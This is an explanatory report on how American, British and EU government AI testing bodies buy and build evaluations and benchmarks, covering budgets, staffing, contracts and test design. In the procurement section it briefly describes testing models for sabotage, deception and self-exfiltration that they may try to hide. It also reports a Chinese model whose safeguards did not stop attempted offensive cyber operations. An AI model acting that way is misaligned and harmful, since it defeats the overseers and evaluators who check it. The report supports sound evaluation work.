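# How Governments Contract Out the Building of AI Evaluations and Benchmarks

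## The testing bodies, their contractors and the parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. It may measure what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards resist attack. Developers, the companies that train the models, test their own products. Since 2023 governments have also set up small offices, called testing bodies, to measure what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Testing bodies often have a contractor write the tests. A contractor is an outside organisation that builds or runs evaluations for a testing body, whatever the legal form of the agreement. In October 2026, for example, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of chemistry tests, through a partnership with the American testing body, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

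The three main buyers in this report are testing bodies of the United States government, the British government and the European Commission. They differ most in what they can require of a developer.

### The three buyers

The American body has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The text below uses the name in force at the time.

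The newest name follows a presidential order of 29 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, but keeps the same legal definition. In an American document from late 2026, "SI" therefore means AI of any kind, including ordinary chatbots.

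The office's name has changed more than its remit. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists the guidelines it published as the AI Safety Institute for the responsible design and use of advanced models, including draft advice to developers on preventing deliberate misuse. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop judged at the time that the primary role looked "more or less the same". That seems right for testing, though the language shifted from safety to security and competition. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the present remit includes assessing foreign models and conducting unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national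 security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Who directs CAISSI is less clear. In October 2026 the news website The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later two former officials said the centre reported informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST was then the centre's acting director.

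The office has depended on developers' consent under all three of its names. NIST's page refers to "voluntary agreements" with the companies that build models and those that evaluate them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary. The framework came two months after an executive order on testing before release. In late September, six large companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes these as a continuation of self-regulation. Consent matters less when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run it. CAISI evaluated two such models from China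 in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

The British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the notice of a contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the institute's mission as minimising "the surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute evaluates the most advanced models and studies ways to reduce the risks it finds. Its testing, like the American office's, depends on agreement with developers. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) groups the two together on this point and distinguishes them from the European body.

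That third body, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. It enforces the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, including the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists the office's powers to request information and documents, order corrective action and impose fines. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic funder, gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the office would have binding authority over the developers of the most advanced models, and has paid the nonprofit FAR.AI to develop tests of manipulation for the office's use. A test result in Brussels can therefore become evidence in a case against a company, whereas in Washington or London it mainly informs the government and the developer.

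### What an evaluation consists of

The three bodies share much of their vocabulary. Their governments all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members and began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers most of the parts described below. An invented, harmless school chemistry question can show how these parts fit together.

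A class measures the acetic acid in vinegar by titration. Each student adds sodium hydroxide solution to the vinegar from a burette, a graduated glass tube, until an indicator changes colour, and then calculates the amount of acid from the volume added. One student rinsed her burette with water and filled it while it was still wet. Will her result be too high or too low, and why? It will be too high. The leftover water dilutes the sodium hydroxide, so she needs a larger volume to neutralise the acid and therefore overestimates how much acid the vinegar contains.

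**The threat or capability.** A testing body starts with a concern, for example that models could help an untrained person rescue a failing chemical procedure. It then picks a capability to measure, in this case finding the fault in a laboratory procedure. The International Network asks evaluators to define the capability precisely, state what the definition excludes, and measure its component skills separately. A workable definition might be that the model, given a written account of a procedure containing one mistake, identifies the mistake's effect and explains it. This excludes the manual skill of handling glassware. The vinegar question also requires no arithmetic, so a model that reasons well about burettes but calculates badly loses no marks. A high score alone cannot establish that good answers to such questions indicate the ability to rescue a dangerous procedure. That depends on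 the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure.

The vinegar question is one item, meaning a single question or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. The International Network prefers "evaluation" for the set of tasks and notes that others call it a benchmark. In this report, "evaluation" is the broader term and also covers experts' attacks on safeguards and studies with human participants.

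The number of items limits how precise a score can be. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, and the items are independent draws from the same kind of task, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that gets 70 of 100 items right, this comes to about 4.6 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 61 to 79 percent. Halving the width of that interval takes 400 items.

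Difficulty also matters. The leading models of 2026 would very probably all get the vinegar question right, and a benchmark full of such questions would be saturated, meaning that top models score too high on it to be told apart. Seeing the questions during training also inflates a model's score. Testers usually guard against this with held-out items, which they keep secret so that developers cannot train on them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST has a testing programme that grades models on its own data.

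**The scoring rule.** The simplest version of the vinegar question offers three choices: too high, too low, unchanged. A program can mark it instantly, but a model that guesses will be right a third of the time, and the mark doesn't show how the model reasoned. The open version needs a rubric, a set of written criteria that a person or a program uses to grade the answer. One possible rubric gives no points for the wrong direction, one point for "too high" with a missing or mistaken reason, and two points for "too high" with the dilution explained. When there are thousands of answers, testers often have a second AI model grade them using the rubric. The International Network advises checking that model's grades against human judgements on a representative sample of answers. It also warns that automatic marking can lead testers to favour whatever is easy to mark, which in the vinegar case would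 mean keeping the three choices and dropping the explanation.

The **human baseline** is the performance of people on the same items. A model's score of 70 percent means little without one. If chemistry teachers average 90 percent and first-year students 55, the model falls between them. If the teachers average only 40, the same score is either alarming or a sign that the items are faulty. The baseline also has sampling error, so one drawn from a handful of volunteers is unreliable.

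**The software that runs the model.** A program sends each item to the model, collects the answer, passes it to the grader and keeps a log. Two common frameworks are Inspect, which UK AISI built, and Moonshot, from Singapore. The tester chooses how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, which tools it has, and whether its safeguards are on. A model with internet access may look up the answers to a public benchmark instead of working them out.

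Much of the labour at this stage goes into elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails the vinegar question under one prompt may pass when told to trace each step of the calculation. But a tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score rises may end up fitting them to those particular questions. The International Network therefore suggests splitting the items three ways: two to five for first exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompts, and 20 to 30 percent, unseen until the end, for the reported score. On a benchmark of 100 items that could leave 25 for the final test, and a score of 70 percent would then have a confidence interval of about 18 points on either side. The network calls these shares a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of each set matters more. With a large benchmark, testers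 can reserve a much greater share for the final test.

When a model attempts the same item several times, the evaluator also has to choose how to combine the results. Suppose the model earns full marks on the vinegar question in 60 percent of its attempts. Averaged over attempts, the item contributes 0.6. If the rule instead counts the item as solved when at least one of three attempts succeeds, the expected value is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, provided the attempts are independent. The average is appropriate for measuring reliability, while the second rule is appropriate for a threat in which the user can try again and can recognise a good answer on sight.

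The last part is the **report**, which gives the score with its uncertainty, the version of the model, the settings and the limits of the test. A careful report on the vinegar benchmark would cover only how well the model finds faults in written procedures, unless separate evidence connected that skill to chemical weapons. The public may never see the report. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August 2026 why the American office had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

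The same worry can lead to an evaluation without a benchmark. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. A tester could give 100 students an account of the failed titration, let half of them consult the model and the other half use only an ordinary internet search, and count how many in each group find the wet burette. This addresses the original worry more directly than any score of the model alone, because it measures how much the model helps a person. The method is not yet settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide that is open for public comment until February 2027.

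### Four jobs

Producing such a report involves four jobs, and a testing body can buy each separately. The first is deciding what to measure. The second is building the test, which means writing the vinegar question and a few hundred others, drafting the rubrics, and recruiting the teachers for the baseline. The third is running the test on a particular model, which includes elicitation and requires access to that model. The fourth is interpreting the results, such as judging whether 70 percent on fault-finding is a reason for concern.

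Official guidance divides the work similarly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide in three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's guide covers objectives and running the evaluation, but not interpretation. Neither guide includes a building stage. In the first part of NIST's guide, evaluators select a benchmark, while the network's guide is for evaluators who use existing tests and expressly excludes making new ones.

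A testing body may build an evaluation with its own staff. The AI Office's recruitment notice, for example, lists both developing benchmarks and carrying out evaluations among the tasks of its technology specialists. When a contractor builds the evaluation, it is hard to separate deciding what to test from building the test. The buyer may have asked for a test of fault-finding, but whoever writes the rubric decides whether "too high", with no reason given, earns a point. If it does, a model can get half the marks on the vinegar question without understanding dilution.

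## Why testing bodies buy evaluations and what they keep in house

Building a test takes staff, specialist knowledge and time. Founders Pledge describes CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office as small teams that have to subcontract or use outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". Founders Pledge funds some of that outside work, so it has an interest in the claim, but the finances of CAISI, the American office, support it.

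### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million, according to the think tank IFP, and the rest came from a $10 million federal technology loan spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the entire budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. IFP estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, and $84 million to do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million.

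Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, which would be a little under $90 million, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

Yet the British institute buys evaluations too, so a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation. Even IFP's $84 million plan includes roughly $7 million for contracts and grants, a tenth of the cost of staff and overheads. IFP says the money is meant to bring in specialised expertise "without building all capabilities in-house".

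The shortage in Brussels was most visible in the months before August 2026, when the AI Office's powers over developers were due to take effect. Founders Pledge judged that regulators had the authority to test the most advanced models but not yet the means to test for the right risks. The nonprofit Apart Research set up a six-month task force to carry out manipulation evaluations for the office before then. Contracting out can help an office meet such a deadline because a contractor may already have a team in place, while the office would have to wait for recruits.

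### Pay and hiring rules

More money alone would not let a government office hire the people it wants. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what private companies offer even AI staff of median ability. The institute also blames slow hiring and divestment rules, which can require recruits to sell shares. A researcher who leaves a developer may hold much of her wealth in the company whose models she would be testing.

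Contracting lets the office use experts who earn more than its pay scale allows, because the contractor sets its own salaries. The experts are no cheaper this way, but the office can engage them for a few months without creating a permanent post.

In December 2025 CAISI was looking for people through federal hiring, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. By the end of September 2026 federal hiring had almost stopped. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six teams and marks each as not hiring. The centre employs only American citizens, and most of its work is in person.

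Politics has further narrowed the pool of candidates. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If people can lose their jobs at the testing body because they once worked for a developer, some of the best-qualified candidates may prefer to work for a contractor.

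### Specialists, deadlines and saturated tests

Some tests require rare expertise that a testing body needs only occasionally. A benchmark on chemical weapons, for example, needs chemists who know where a synthesis is likely to fail. Once they have written and checked the items, the testing body may have no more work for them until the next version. A testing body can also turn to other parts of the government. IFP expects CAISI would develop tests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy. IFP assigns few staff to tests of general ability because it thinks industry already does these well.

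Demand for testing is also uneven, because developers decide when to release their models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The White House hurriedly set up a task force that spring when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. IFP reports that the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later.

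CAISI had to work quickly on GLM-5.2 as well. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. CAISI used its own set of tests. Three weeks is enough to run existing tests but hardly enough to write and check several hundred new items and recruit people for a human baseline. Whoever builds the tests therefore has to do so before anyone knows which model they will be used on.

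In May 2026, Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns as director, explained why the office works with outsiders, saying that "expanded industry collaborations help us scale our work" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). He seems to have meant testing agreements with developers, so the remark is only indirect evidence about buying benchmarks.

Builders must also replace tests that have become too easy for models. The scale NIST (2026) used to compare GLM-5.2 with other models shows how quickly this can happen. A gain of 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds that a model solves a task by ten. If one model solves half of a set of equally difficult tasks, a model 400 points higher solves 91 percent of them (odds of 10 to 1). A model 800 points higher solves 99 percent (odds of 100 to 1), and the set is saturated.

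IFP expects tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers could build a first set and then move on to running it. That seems optimistic, since models have saturated several hard public benchmarks within a year or two. Temporary contractors would suit a single early burst of construction, but if tests need constant replacement, the case for a permanent staff of builders is stronger.

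### NIST's earlier evaluation campaigns

Government testers relied on outside help long before today's AI models. For decades, NIST's Information Access Division has organised evaluations of speech and language technology, biometrics and search in which many research groups test their systems on the same data.

The Text REtrieval Conference, which NIST has run since 1992, shows how the work divides. NIST distributes a collection of documents and a list of topics. Each participating group runs its own search system and returns a ranked list of documents for every topic. The collection is too large to read in full, so assessors read only the documents near the top of the groups' lists and mark each one relevant or not. NIST then uses their judgements as the answer key to score every group. In the speech campaigns, the Linguistic Data Consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, collected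 and transcribed many of the recordings, while NIST wrote the evaluation plans and computed the scores.

In a May 2025 notice, the division sought small businesses that could support this kind of work (NIST, 2025). The contractor would write and refine topics and queries, and would judge and annotate text, video, audio and images. It would decide whether two pieces of content came from the same source and whether someone had tampered with them. It would also recruit people with particular expertise for studies of how humans use technology. NIST described developing new evaluation methods as the division's own task. The notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything, though NIST anticipated a contract under which it could order work as needed.

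Most of these tasks have counterparts in a modern benchmark: a topic statement corresponds to an item, and a set of relevance judgements to an answer key. But much of what NIST sought in these campaigns was careful reading, listening and labelling, which its staff could check by doing a sample themselves. A testing body that buys a benchmark on chemical weapons may be paying for knowledge that nobody in the office has, so its staff may be unable to tell a good item from a bad one.

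### A classified benchmark

Secrecy is one reason for governments to build evaluations themselves. Held-out items have to stay hidden from developers, and a test of hacking ability may contain software flaws that are not publicly known. The United States has given its security agencies the leading role in tests of this kind.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, the developer of such a model can give the government access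 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

NIST has a minor role. The three bodies must consult its director when they develop the benchmark. The NSA's director then decides whether a model is covered, after consulting listed officials, none of whom are from NIST.

The order makes agencies responsible for the process but does not specify who will write the items, and it does not forbid the use of contractors. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources and roles for developing a benchmark unclear. Agencies with a new task, no new money and a 60-day deadline have much the same reasons to use contractors as CAISI had. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating sensitive information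 about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A contractor's computers may be easier to break into, but moving the material to government systems does not remove the risk.

Building tests in-house also lets an office accumulate knowledge. The people who build a test know which items they discarded and why, and which scoring rules they tried first, which helps them interpret odd results. IFP notes that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Someone who wrote the question will usually see this faster. A contractor's staff take such knowledge with them when the contract ends, unless the buyer has asked for a record of it.

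Public accountability is a weaker argument for building this benchmark in house. In principle, a government office answers to the legislature for the tests it builds, while a contractor answers mainly to its client, but secrecy removes much of that advantage. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* asks who gets to evaluate the most powerful systems, on what terms, and who learns the results, and argues that the arrangement's opacity undermines public trust.

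### The proposal for research centres as assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises a separate objection, that the NSA helps set the standard and its director then decides which models meet it. No outside party with technical expertise can catch mistakes.

In the full argument, which the federation also included in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu says that if the director designates a model that does not warrant it, the developer loses time and the government wastes effort, but if the director misses a dangerous model, it may reach the public without the necessary safeguards. Liu adds that developers cannot examine a classified test or verify that the government applies it evenly. Since the scheme is voluntary, some may stay away.

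The remedy would be to bring in federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits usually run under long-term agreements with a sponsoring government agency. Liu names four candidates that already do classified work, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

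Under the proposal, the agencies that the order names would still build the benchmark. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign the model to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access. The centre would test the model on isolated computers and keep full logs. For each standard, it would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would use the report to make the final decision. Liu's precedent is the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

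This would contract out the running of the test but leave the agencies to build it. It only partly answers the objection, because the NSA would still make the decision and help set the standard. The centres would be independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors them. They could readily report that a test run had gone wrong, but might find it harder to tell their sponsor that the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

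Liu concedes that adding another participant would increase costs and require more time for coordination between agencies. Liu's memo suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year, which is two to five times CAISI's 2026 budget, and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Liu argues that the cost is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. But Liu does not estimate the delay, which could be a serious problem because the scheme allows at most 30 days of access. The task order, the tests and the classified report would all have to fit into that time for the findings to influence the release.

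A related plan would put a centre of this kind at the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that such centres combine the flexibility of private organisations with the mission of a federal agency. This would give a testing body an option between hiring staff and buying evaluations. Evaluation builders would work outside the civil service but for one public sponsor over many years, so they could accumulate the knowledge that short contracts tend to scatter.

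### The restrictions of June 2026

A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction reportedly arose from a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

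Control of the office had already begun to shift in about April, when, Reuters reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to both men at the end of June asking them to let publication resume. In the letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argues that open findings help later researchers, including the private organisations that build benchmarks. He also reads the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Liu thinks the same passage is about which models are covered, and the wording allows either reading.

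NIST still published some work during the pause. It released the assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and later published material on its successor, GLM-5.3, and on a joint evaluation with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote that the joint evaluation found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna also complained that CAISI was no longer publishing results on how models manipulate their outputs. Assessments of Chinese models and guidance for evaluators appeared after June, so ABC News was too broad in November when it described an office that "has stopped publishing its research". The pattern suggests that the pause mainly affected reviews of American models.

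The reported pause covered reviews of models, so Scale AI did not breach it by publishing DualChem in October. Outside researchers can now see how a contractor tests for dangerous chemical knowledge and look for faults in the test. But the government's own findings about leading American models may stay private, in which case outside researchers could not check them.

### What the testing bodies build themselves

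UK AISI's best-known product is Inspect, open-source software released in May 2024. A test written for Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the items, the solver defines how each item is put to the model, including the prompt, the tools and the number of steps allowed, and the scorer marks the result. For the vinegar question, the dataset would contain the titration description and the correct answer, the solver might add an instruction to reason step by step, and the scorer could be a second model that applies the rubric.

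This separation is useful to a buyer. UK AISI can take a dataset from a contractor and run it with its own solver, which may contain elicitation methods it prefers not to share. It can also replace the scorer if the marking looks too generous. The contractor never needs access to the model, and the institute can repeat the test on the next model without going back to the contractor. However, the institute can't tell whether the items are good just by owning the software, because badly written questions also run without errors.

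UK AISI also does much of its own testing. Transformer found that the documentation OpenAI published for GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic published for Mythos and a related model, Fable, lists several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by its American counterpart, CAISI. The comparison covers only what the developers chose to publish, so it may understate CAISI's work.

CAISI also builds evaluations itself. On its careers page, NIST describes chemistry, biology and cyber specialists who develop, run and interpret evaluations, a team that builds infrastructure for large tests with a quick turnaround, and another that checks whether benchmarks are valid. Expertise in validity also helps CAISI when it buys tests, because its staff can question a contractor's claims about what a benchmark measures. It is uncertain how much of this capacity remains, because hiring is closed and, according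 to Reuters, three senior officials are due to move to the White House.

### Which of the four jobs each body has kept

All three bodies have kept a large role in deciding what to measure, though in the United States that job is now divided. NIST gives CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations of national security risks, while Executive Order 14409 assigns the classified cyber threshold to the security agencies. The AI Office has less freedom than the other two bodies because its tests must serve the rules it enforces.

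The testing bodies all share the work of building evaluations with contractors. CAISI's chemistry and biology team creates benchmarks, and the office also worked with Scale AI on DualChem. UK AISI wrote Inspect and engaged Rethink Priorities as a partner for research and evaluations in cyber and autonomous capabilities. The AI Office has advertised for specialists to develop benchmarks and has turned to FAR.AI for tests of manipulation.

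CAISI and UK AISI mostly run tests on new models themselves, as in their joint work on Kimi K3. The AI Office has shared more of this work, since Apart Research's task force was to conduct evaluations as well as supply measures for the office to use.

All three bodies interpret results themselves, and the AI Office could hardly contract this work out, because a finding may lead to a fine. In the United States, CAISI interprets its results but has little say in what the government does next. It appears to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before they went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the government's decision to restrict the models.

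## Agreements used in the United States

NIST can use several legal forms to get outside help with an evaluation, and they commit the government to very different things. Under some, NIST only asks who could do the work. Under others, it may agree on terms with a company without ordering anything yet, or share a research project with a company it does not pay.

### Sources-sought notices

A purchase often begins with a sources-sought notice, in which an agency describes work it may want and asks who could do it. Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets* (2025) explains that agencies use these notices for market research before they draft a solicitation, the formal invitation to bid. The agency does not commit to buying anything, and companies respond at their own expense.

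In March of that year NIST (2025) published a notice of this kind for the US AI Safety Institute, as the office then was. It wanted help in testing how well advanced models can assist with software engineering and with AI research itself. A contractor would take on one or more of four tasks:

- building benchmarks and scoring mechanisms for automated evaluation;
- writing tasks for automated evaluation, with a human baseline such as the time experts need to complete each one;
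- designing and implementing protocols or methods for evaluating models;
- building the infrastructure that generates tasks, scoring mechanisms and the simulated environments in which a model works.

The infrastructure could stay useful longer than the other purchases. A benchmark loses its value once the leading models saturate it, but a buyer with working software for generating tasks can produce replacements if its own staff know how to use the software.

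NIST also listed five groups of capabilities that the work might measure:

- software development, such as implementing a project from a specification, fixing bugs and deploying code;
- research on advanced models, such as forming hypotheses about a model's design and running repeated experiments to test them;
- the engineering behind that research, such as managing a large training run;
- subverting the development or use of software or AI, for example through sabotage, deception or self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control;
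- anything else that would significantly help to automate this work or create related risks.

Subversion is much harder to turn into test items than software development. A program can score a bug fix by running the repaired code and checking the output. To test for subversion, the builder has to create a situation in which the model could do damage, then write a scoring rule that detects damage the model may have tried to hide. A contractor who is good at building software development benchmarks won't necessarily be good at this.

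Companies had ten days to reply in at most 15 pages. They had to describe their experience and staffing, and NIST asked those that had done similar work for their prices, which it would keep confidential and use for budgeting. It also asked for the identifier from each company's active registration in the federal contracting system, and warned that registration can take several weeks. That must have made it hard for small research groups with no previous government work to answer in time, though such groups had built some of the best-known tests of AI research skills.

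NIST does not appear to have awarded a contract under this notice. In September 2025 NIST (2025) published another notice, this time seeking datasets for evaluating AI systems. It again listed software engineering and AI research and development among the subjects, but the new list was far longer and included fraud, jailbreaks, sycophancy and geopolitical preferences. NIST now wanted to hear from sources that might provide all the services it described, whereas in March a company could offer just one. Washington Technology reported that NIST aimed to find out whether commercial suppliers of such datasets existed.

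The reappearance of software engineering on the September list is weak evidence that NIST had found no contractor for the earlier work. The list also included cyber, chemical and biological tests, and NIST had arranged outside help with all of those only weeks before.

The cyber work also shows how easily a contract can be missed. OrangeSlices AI's *NIST Sources Sought* reproduces a similar request for evaluations of models' cyber capabilities, in the same format of contractor tasks and model capabilities. The order that seems to have followed has a different name and number. According to HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025), NIST hired Analygence for a year from 1 September 2025, for up to $2.1 million. NIST placed the order under an existing contract for cybersecurity and privacy support, for which several companies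 had already qualified, and two of them bid. No document explicitly connects the order to the earlier notice, but the subject is the same. NIST could have bought the software engineering work the same way, under a general support contract whose title does not mention AI.

### The chemical and biological ordering agreements

The path from market research to paid work is better documented for chemistry and biology. NIST asked for responses by 13 November 2024 and listed six possible tasks, which went beyond writing questions. Contractors might attack models' safeguards, evaluate models before and after release, or devise ways to test biological design. They might also run laboratory uplift studies, in which people without expert training would attempt harmless procedures that stand in for dangerous ones.

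One of the tasks combined two of these methods. NIST wanted new automated benchmarks "grounded in the results of human uplift studies", which would address the construct validity problem that the vinegar question raised. If the models that help people most in the laboratory also score highest on a benchmark, the buyer has some reason to trust the benchmark as a cheap substitute for repeating the experiment with every new model, which few buyers could afford.

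By the following May, NIST had issued a formal request for quotations, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), with responses due on 17 June. It had amended the request four times, and the latest amendment changed the statement of work, so the tasks that companies bid on may differ from those in the November list. No contractor was already doing the work. NIST warned bidders that it did not yet have the approvals required under the president's cost-efficiency order, that it might have to cancel, and that it would not reimburse them if it did.

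It did not cancel. On 14 August 2025 NIST concluded agreements with five organisations:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large nonprofit research organisation in Ohio;
- Deloitte Consulting;
- Frontier Design Group, a company in Virginia;
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Massachusetts;
- Signature Science, a scientific consulting firm in Texas.

The purchase continued through a change of administration and a change in the office's name. NIST justified it in November 2024 by citing President Biden's executive order on AI. Eleven months later, Signature Science (2025) cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan when it announced that it had been selected.

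Each of the five holds a basic ordering agreement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Basic ordering agreements* defines this as a written understanding that sets the terms for future orders, describes the goods or services as specifically as practicable, and fixes a method for pricing them. It adds that such an agreement "is not a contract" and must not imply that the government will place an order. The cyber work had a firmer basis because Analygence worked under an indefinite-delivery contract, which normally guarantees each holder a minimum amount of business.

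The form suits a buyer who expects to need a kind of work repeatedly but cannot yet specify the items, quantities or prices. A testing body fits this description fairly well. In 2025, CAISI could be confident that it would want more biology tests, but it could hardly have known which skills the models of 2027 would have or which existing tests they would have saturated.

Before placing an order under the agreement, the contracting officer, who has authority to commit the government's money, must obtain competition for the order under the usual rules and make sure that the agreement does not put other bidders at a disadvantage. The two sides then normally settle a price before work begins. The contractor may start earlier only if the order caps what the government can owe and either the agreement provides for prompt pricing or the need is unusually urgent. The agreement must also specify when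 an order becomes binding, which might be when NIST issues it, when the contractor accepts it, or after a set number of days if the contractor has not rejected it.

These agreements therefore save less time than they may seem to. The standard clauses are ready, but the agency still has to define the work, compare offers and agree a price. SecureBio's first order took effect on 17 October 2025, two months after the agreements began and eleven months after the deadline for the original market research. Later orders should be quicker, but it is still doubtful whether NIST could commission a new benchmark this way in time to assess a worrying model that had already appeared. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in about three weeks.

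NIST pays only for what it orders. The $3 million in the award notice is the most it may order under the agreements, and it could in principle spend none of it. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists SecureBio's first order at $331,800, or 11 percent of the maximum. That amount is an obligation, meaning money the government has legally committed, and SecureBio may receive it only as the work proceeds.

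The five organisations appear to share the ceiling, since NIST gave $3 million as the total in a notice covering all five. This is slightly uncertain because Federal Compass lists the same figure for SecureBio's agreement alone. If each organisation had its own ceiling, the combined limit would be $15 million.

A $3 million ceiling shared by all the agreements would be small. The agreements run for one base year, from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026, and NIST can extend them one year at a time for up to four more years. Spread evenly over all five years, $3 million comes to $600,000 a year for the whole group. IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs $350,000 a year, so $600,000 would pay for fewer than two, and SecureBio's order would pay for slightly less than one. The cyber order, which attracted far less attention, allows up to $2.1 million in a single year, more than three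 times the group's $600,000. About a quarter of the way through that year, $813,700 had been obligated, according to HigherGov.

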